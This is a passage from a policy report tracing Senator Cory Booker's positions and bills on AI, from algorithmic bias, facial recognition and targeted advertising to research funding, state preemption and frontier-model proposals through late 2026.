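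On December 16, nine members of Congress wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Clarke and Wyden led the letter, and Booker co-signed it. They asked whether Google planned to review Gebru's firing and what its policies were for publishing research, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2020). They also raised the risk of bias in language models and the influence of companies over AI research.

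Pichai had promised staff a review a week earlier, as Jercich noted in *Google CEO weighs in on AI ethicist's controversial departure*, so the lawmakers did not prompt it. He apologized to staff that the episode had "seeded doubts", as Allyn (2020) reported in *Google Employees Demand Company Rehire Black Scientist Who Spoke Up About Diversity*. Google finished the review in February 2021 and announced new procedures for employees' departures, but did not publish its findings. Around the same time, it fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru.

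### The request for an audit

Booker himself led the next letter to Google, dated June 1, 2021. Wyden, Markey, Mark Warner of Virginia and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut also signed. TheGrio's *Senate Dems push for Google racial equity audit* said the two women's firings had prompted the letter, but much of it was about Google's products.

One example was an image-recognition tool that reportedly labeled a thermometer an "electronic device" in a light-skinned hand and a "gun" in a dark-skinned one, according to Fox Business' *Sen. Booker, Dem lawmakers urge Google to conduct 'racial equity audit'* (2021). Another was an app for identifying skin conditions. Google's researchers trained it on 64,837 images, only 3.5% of which came from people with brown, dark brown or black skin. The senators also said Google's systems kept Black people from seeing ads for housing, jobs and education.

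They asked Alphabet to have outside experts in law and civil rights conduct a racial equity audit, a study of how its products and workplace affected people of different races. Facebook and Airbnb had already done something similar. Such an audit could be more than a formality, since Facebook's auditors had publicly criticized the company's "vexing and heartbreaking decisions", according to KPBS's *Senate Democrats Urge Google To Investigate Racial Bias In Its Tools*.

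In September 2021, about three months after the letter, Alphabet hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct a civil rights audit. WilmerHale's *Report On Google Civil Rights Audit* (2023) covered Google's workforce, its main products (including AI and advertising), and its wider effects on society. Google released the report on March 3, 2023, hours after the Washington Post revealed that the audit existed, and put it at the bottom of a web page about human rights.

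The senators got some of what they had asked for. The audit was external and broad, but Alphabet chose the firm and kept the project quiet for a year and a half. The recommendations highlighted in the press were mainly about speech, rather than the thermometer and skin-condition cases. WilmerHale told Google, and YouTube in particular, to review its policies on hate speech and harassment, according to the Malay Mail (2023).

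Booker's letter was probably one of several influences on Google's decision to conduct the audit. The timing suggests a connection, but WilmerHale called the audit voluntary, and others wanted one too. The civil-rights group Color of Change had written to Google before the senators did. *Clarke, Schakowsky and Colleagues Pen a Letter to Google Demanding an Audit* (2021), from Representative Yvette Clarke's office, announced a House letter six days after Booker's. According to ICCR (2023), a coalition of investors, Alphabet shareholders also filed a proposal for a racial equity audit and withdrew it in 2023 after reaching an agreement. *Google conducting civil rights audit, caving to years of pressure*, Entireweb's copy of the Post's report, credited advocates and Democratic lawmakers in general.

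### A ban on targeted advertising

An audit might find that an ad system hides housing ads from Black users, but Google would still decide what to do about it. The Banning Surveillance Advertising Act, which Booker introduced in the Senate in January 2022, would have taken away much of that choice. Representatives Anna Eshoo of California and Jan Schakowsky of Illinois led the bill in the House.

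The bill would have stopped companies such as Google and Facebook from using personal data to decide who sees an ad. They could still have matched an ad to the page around it, such as an apartment listing beside an article about moving, or to a broad location such as a city. The bill would also have barred advertisers from targeting people by race, sex or religion, or with personal data bought from brokers. The FTC and state attorneys general could have enforced it, and individuals could have sued for up to $1,000 over a negligent violation and up to $5,000 over a deliberate or reckless one.

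This deals with Booker's 2019 complaint about Facebook's ad-delivery system more directly than an impact assessment would. Without personal data, the system would have little basis for choosing who sees a housing ad, so nobody would have to measure or prove bias.

The ban would still allow some steering. A landlord could advertise only in a mostly white suburb, or only beside articles that mostly white people read. The ban would also block useful targeting, such as a training program trying to reach Black women who want to become electricians, and small businesses would lose a cheap way to find customers. If the main worry is discrimination in housing, job and credit ads, a ban limited to those ads would do much less harm. Booker had other reasons for the wider ban, including privacy and the spread of misinformation, and the case for it depends heavily on them. The bill went to committee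 and lapsed without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2023.

### Limits on facial recognition

Booker's two facial-recognition bills are also closer to bans than to audits. In the fall of 2019 he introduced the Senate version of the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act, which Clarke led in the House. It would have banned facial recognition and similar technology in public housing and in certain other rental housing that HUD subsidizes. Landlords without those subsidies could still have used it. The bill would also have required HUD to report to Congress on where the housing covered by the ban already used the technology and how it affected tenants.

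Gebru's research on error rates supports part of the case for a ban, because a door camera that fails more often on darker skin will lock out more Black tenants. Congress could address that by setting an accuracy standard. The stronger reason for a ban is that even an accurate camera gives the landlord a record of when each tenant comes and goes and who visits, and people in public housing often can't afford to move somewhere without a camera.

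In February 2020, Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon introduced the Ethical Use of Facial Recognition Act, with Booker as its cosponsor, to restrict government use of the technology. The bill would have required federal officials to get a warrant to use facial recognition until Congress passed a law setting rules for it, and would have created a commission to recommend those rules. It would also have barred states and cities from spending federal money on the technology.

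The warrant exception makes the moratorium more moderate than it sounds, since police could still have searched for a murder suspect with a judge's approval. But the moratorium had no end date, and Congress is slow, so a temporary limit could easily have become permanent. It also left a large gap, because a city police department that paid for the software itself could have kept using it without a warrant.

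Neither bill got a vote, and both lapsed in January 2021.

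## Booker on advanced AI models, research funding and state AI laws

Booker has said less about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, than about biased software. Much of the evidence of his views on it comes from a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticizes the AI industry.

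### The exchange with Sam Altman

Booker compared AI to the car, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He said that cars rid New York of horse manure but brought pollution and highway deaths, and that several federal agencies now regulate them. He thought it would be unacceptable for Congress to do nothing about AI. In his questions, he leaned toward creating a new agency but didn't commit to a design.

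Booker didn't think anyone could stop the technology. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. "Nobody's pausing," Booker said, because no one had the power to enforce a pause. Marcus, who had signed the letter, agreed that a pause was unrealistic. Earlier, Marcus had told Booker that there were "more genies yet to come", such as machines that could improve themselves. Booker didn't follow that up and spent most of his remaining time on corporate power.

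Booker found it "really terrifying" that so few companies affected so many lives, and he expected AI to make them more powerful. Altman conceded that only a few companies could afford to train the best models, but he saw some advantage in having fewer companies to watch. He also argued that anyone could still build products on top of OpenAI's models. Booker wasn't convinced. He said he had heard before that a technology would spread opportunity, and he cited his staff's work on biased algorithms and on opportunities that companies don't advertise in certain ZIP codes. He concluded that AI would need "rules of the road", as with seat belts.

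Booker's argument was stronger, because a startup that builds on OpenAI's model still depends on OpenAI's prices and terms. But Marcus warned at the same hearing that heavy requirements could shut out small companies, which would worsen the concentration of power that concerned Booker. Congress could reduce that risk by reserving the heaviest rules for the biggest developers, as Altman himself suggested.

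Booker sounded more relaxed in 2024, when he moderated a panel at the Hill & Valley Forum, a private gathering of lawmakers and people from the technology industry. The panelists were Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; Andrew Ng of the investment firm AI Fund; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In the transcript, Cognitive Revolution's *Implications of AI on the Global Balance of Power*, Booker said he was "almost tired of" fearful predictions about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), then asked whether the fears were overblown or reasonable. He also complained that regulators had nearly strangled the drone industry, but said social media badly needed regulation.

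Ng argued that governments should regulate uses of AI, such as underwriting software, rather than the underlying models. Booker's main bills already work roughly this way, since they apply to decisions about matters such as loans and housing. But this approach can miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, which is dangerous before anyone builds a product with it. Clark allowed for this risk by calling for tests of whether models could be misused in ways that threaten national security.

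Booker pressed the panel for regulation "that we desperately need," but the panelists mostly told him the government should use more AI. He closed by saying that technology was nothing to be afraid of and that he hoped AI wouldn't concentrate wealth and power. He was hosting a friendly event, so some of this may have been politeness. AI has also advanced enormously since 2024, and remarks from then are poor evidence of what he thinks now about catastrophic risk.

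### Prizes and shared computers

Booker's research bills partly respond to his worry about concentration. He leads the AI Grand Challenges Act with Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. They introduced the bill in May 2024, but it did not advance, and they reintroduced it on February 9, 2026. In his office's announcement, Booker said he wanted to "deliver real benefits to people across our state".

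The bill would require the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, to offer prizes for solving specific problems, either in AI itself or by using AI. For each problem, the NSF would publish a target, the rules and a way of measuring success. Every winner would get at least $1 million. The NSF would also have to run at least one competition on the deadliest cancers, with at least $10 million for each winner.

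The U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) lists 16 categories of problems. One covers weaknesses of AI itself, including safety, bias and the difficulty of understanding how a system reaches its answers. But only the cancer competition is required, so the NSF could run the program for years without offering a prize for reducing bias.

Such a prize could do some good. The NSF might offer it for the tenant-screening program with the smallest gap in approvals between Black and white applicants, provided it predicts missed rent as well as current programs do. The NSF would have to choose the measure in public before anyone competed, which would be useful in itself because Optum's hospital program went wrong through a poor choice of measure. But nobody would have to use the winning program, so Larkfield, the landlord from the earlier examples, could keep its old one.

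The bill also provides no money. The NSF could ask other agencies, companies and nonprofits to contribute, but couldn't take their contributions into account when picking winners. A company could still influence the program by offering to pay for a prize on a problem it wanted solved.

The CREATE AI Act deals with the cost of research more directly. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the current version on April 29, 2026, with Booker, Heinrich and Rounds as original cosponsors. It would establish the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, through which researchers, teachers and students could apply for access, in some cases free, to computers, data, AI models and testing facilities. Applicants would have to belong to a university, a nonprofit, a government body or a small business with federal funding.

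Booker said the project would ensure that AI research "isn't shaped only by a small number of large companies", according to *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, from Sen. Heinrich's office. But the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) provides no money. It relies on federal agencies, states and private organizations to supply the computers and data, and the big AI companies have the most to give. Heinrich once put $30 million for the project into a spending bill, a tiny amount compared with what those companies spend on computing.

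More computing power would help outsiders test AI systems whose makers give them access. But the bill would not require anyone to hand over the kind of records that made the Optum study possible.

The CREATE AI Act has probably come closer to passing than any other AI measure Booker backs. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version in the last Congress, and the House Science Committee approved the current House bill in June 2026, according to the House committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). Both research bills have Republican backing and impose no duties on companies, which is presumably why they have met less resistance than the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

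### The fight over state AI laws

States have passed many AI laws while Congress has debated its own. Some Republicans want federal law to preempt, or override, the state laws. In May 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws about AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office. Booker's bills deal with the last category. Under the ban, if New Jersey had ordered landlords like Larkfield to test their scoring programs, it could not have enforced the order until 2035.

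Republicans put the ban into a large budget bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority but has to stick to budget matters. The Senate version therefore made the ban a condition of federal broadband grants. On July 1, 2025, the Senate, including Booker, voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the vote to keep the ban.

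The lopsided vote is weak evidence of what individual senators thought. Rounds, one of Booker's two partners on the prize bill, also voted to remove the ban, although in May he had told Privacy Daily that the idea of a ban was "correct" and that a "hodgepodge" of state rules would be a bad outcome (*Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*, 2025). Heinrich, the other partner, disagreed with him, telling the same publication that preemption would make more sense if Congress had passed a bipartisan AI law first.

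In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered reviving preemption by adding it to the annual defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, he criticized a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force AI models to give false results.

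Booker took his clearest step on this issue six days later, as one of ten cosponsors of Markey's States' Right to Regulate AI Act (S. 3557), which would stop the administration from carrying out the order. Its supporters also filed it as an amendment to a spending package, as Sen. Welch's office announced in *Welch Joins Legislation to Block Trump's Illegal Executive Order* (2026). The bill went to the Commerce Committee, and Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3557* lists no action after that.

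There is a decent case for one national standard. ARI (2025), an AI policy group, wrote that preemption would in principle give developers consistent rules and simplify compliance. Larkfield's vendor is a small company, and if it sold to landlords in 20 states that each required a different test, the testing could use up much of its profit, while a large competitor would barely notice the cost.

But the 2025 ban would have removed the state rules without setting a national standard. Tenants in a state that required testing would have lost that protection. Congress has had since 2019 to pass the Algorithmic Accountability Act and hasn't, which makes it hard to ask states to wait. S. 2164, the 2025 Senate version of that act, leaves state law in force, so Booker seems to want a federal minimum that states can exceed. That would protect tenants better than preemption, but it wouldn't solve the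 vendor's problem.

The argument for a single rule is stronger for frontier models because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so one state's requirements can end up applying nationwide. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and 203 state legislators signed a letter against that provision (State Sen. Michael Moore's office, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026).

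The draft looks narrower than the 2025 ban. A state might still be able to regulate how Larkfield uses its program, since using a program isn't developing a model. Booker doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the draft, although Obernolte is his House partner on the prize bill.

### Bills on the most powerful models

Booker has not led any of the main recent Senate proposals on frontier AI. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced one in September 2025, with no other original sponsors. It would require developers of the most advanced models to put those models through a Department of Energy testing program before release. We can't infer whether Booker supports the bill from the fact that he wasn't an original sponsor.

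A year later, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting a bill on catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear ones, as Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. Two weeks later, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford proposed requiring certain AI companies to disclose more, with enforcement by the FTC, according to Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026).

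A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee it, ABC News reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Booker doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the Klobuchar draft, the disclosure bill or the Sanders ban.

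In his 2023 remark about pausing, Booker predicted that a pause wouldn't happen but allowed that people might have good reasons to want one, so the remark shouldn't be read as opposition to the ban. His prediction looks a little less accurate since Altman announced in August 2026 that OpenAI had temporarily paused some training. But OpenAI chose to do so, and Booker's point was that nobody could force a company to stop.

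That same month, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates, including Booker, whether they supported Sanders's call for companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control" (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*). None backed a halt, and about half didn't respond. When Axios also asked about a moratorium on building data centers, Booker's team pointed to a bill he supports that would make data centers pay for their own energy costs.

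Axios didn't name the bill, but it was almost certainly the Power for the People Act (S. 3682). Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, whose team gave Axios the same answer, introduced it in 2026 with Booker as one of seven original cosponsors. It would have federal energy regulators make data centers pay for the local transmission upgrades they need, according to the *Power for the People Fact Sheet* from Rep. Tonko's office. Grid operators would also have to put data centers in a separate connection queue and favor those that bring their own new power supply.

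If a data center needs $50 million of new power lines and the utility spreads the cost over a million customers, each pays $50 for something they may never use. Under the bill, the data center should pay the $50 million. Booker said that costs "must not be shifted onto working families in places like New Jersey", according to *Van Hollen Leads New Bill to Ensure Americans Aren't Footing the Bill*, from Sen. Van Hollen's office. This is a reasonable policy with some bearing on the question about data centers, but it doesn't address whether companies should build AI that people can't control.

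### What a Democratic Congress could do

In November 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. In a November 19 letter, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote that they could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, and he asked the two contenders for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a plan on AI from the first day (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted more outside testing of AI systems and suggested a special Senate committee on AI. He also raised the possibility of banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Marcus had mentioned this danger to Booker in 2023.

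The majority party runs the committees, so Booker's bills could get the hearings and committee votes that most of them never had, but their sponsors will have to reintroduce them first. Committees could also issue subpoenas, which would have helped with the insurers in 2019. If Booker became chair of his antitrust subcommittee, he could hold hearings on the concentration he complained about to Altman.

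Passing a law is harder. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so even 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The research bills could plausibly pass. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which has no Republican support so far, and the AI Civil Rights Act look much harder to pass.

Democrats will have more power over preemption. Republicans will no longer be able to pass a ban on state AI laws on their own through a budget bill, as they tried in 2025. Anyone who wants a single national standard will need Democratic votes, and Democrats could ask for something in return, such as required bias testing or safety tests for frontier models. Booker would then have to decide how much state authority to give up for a federal law.
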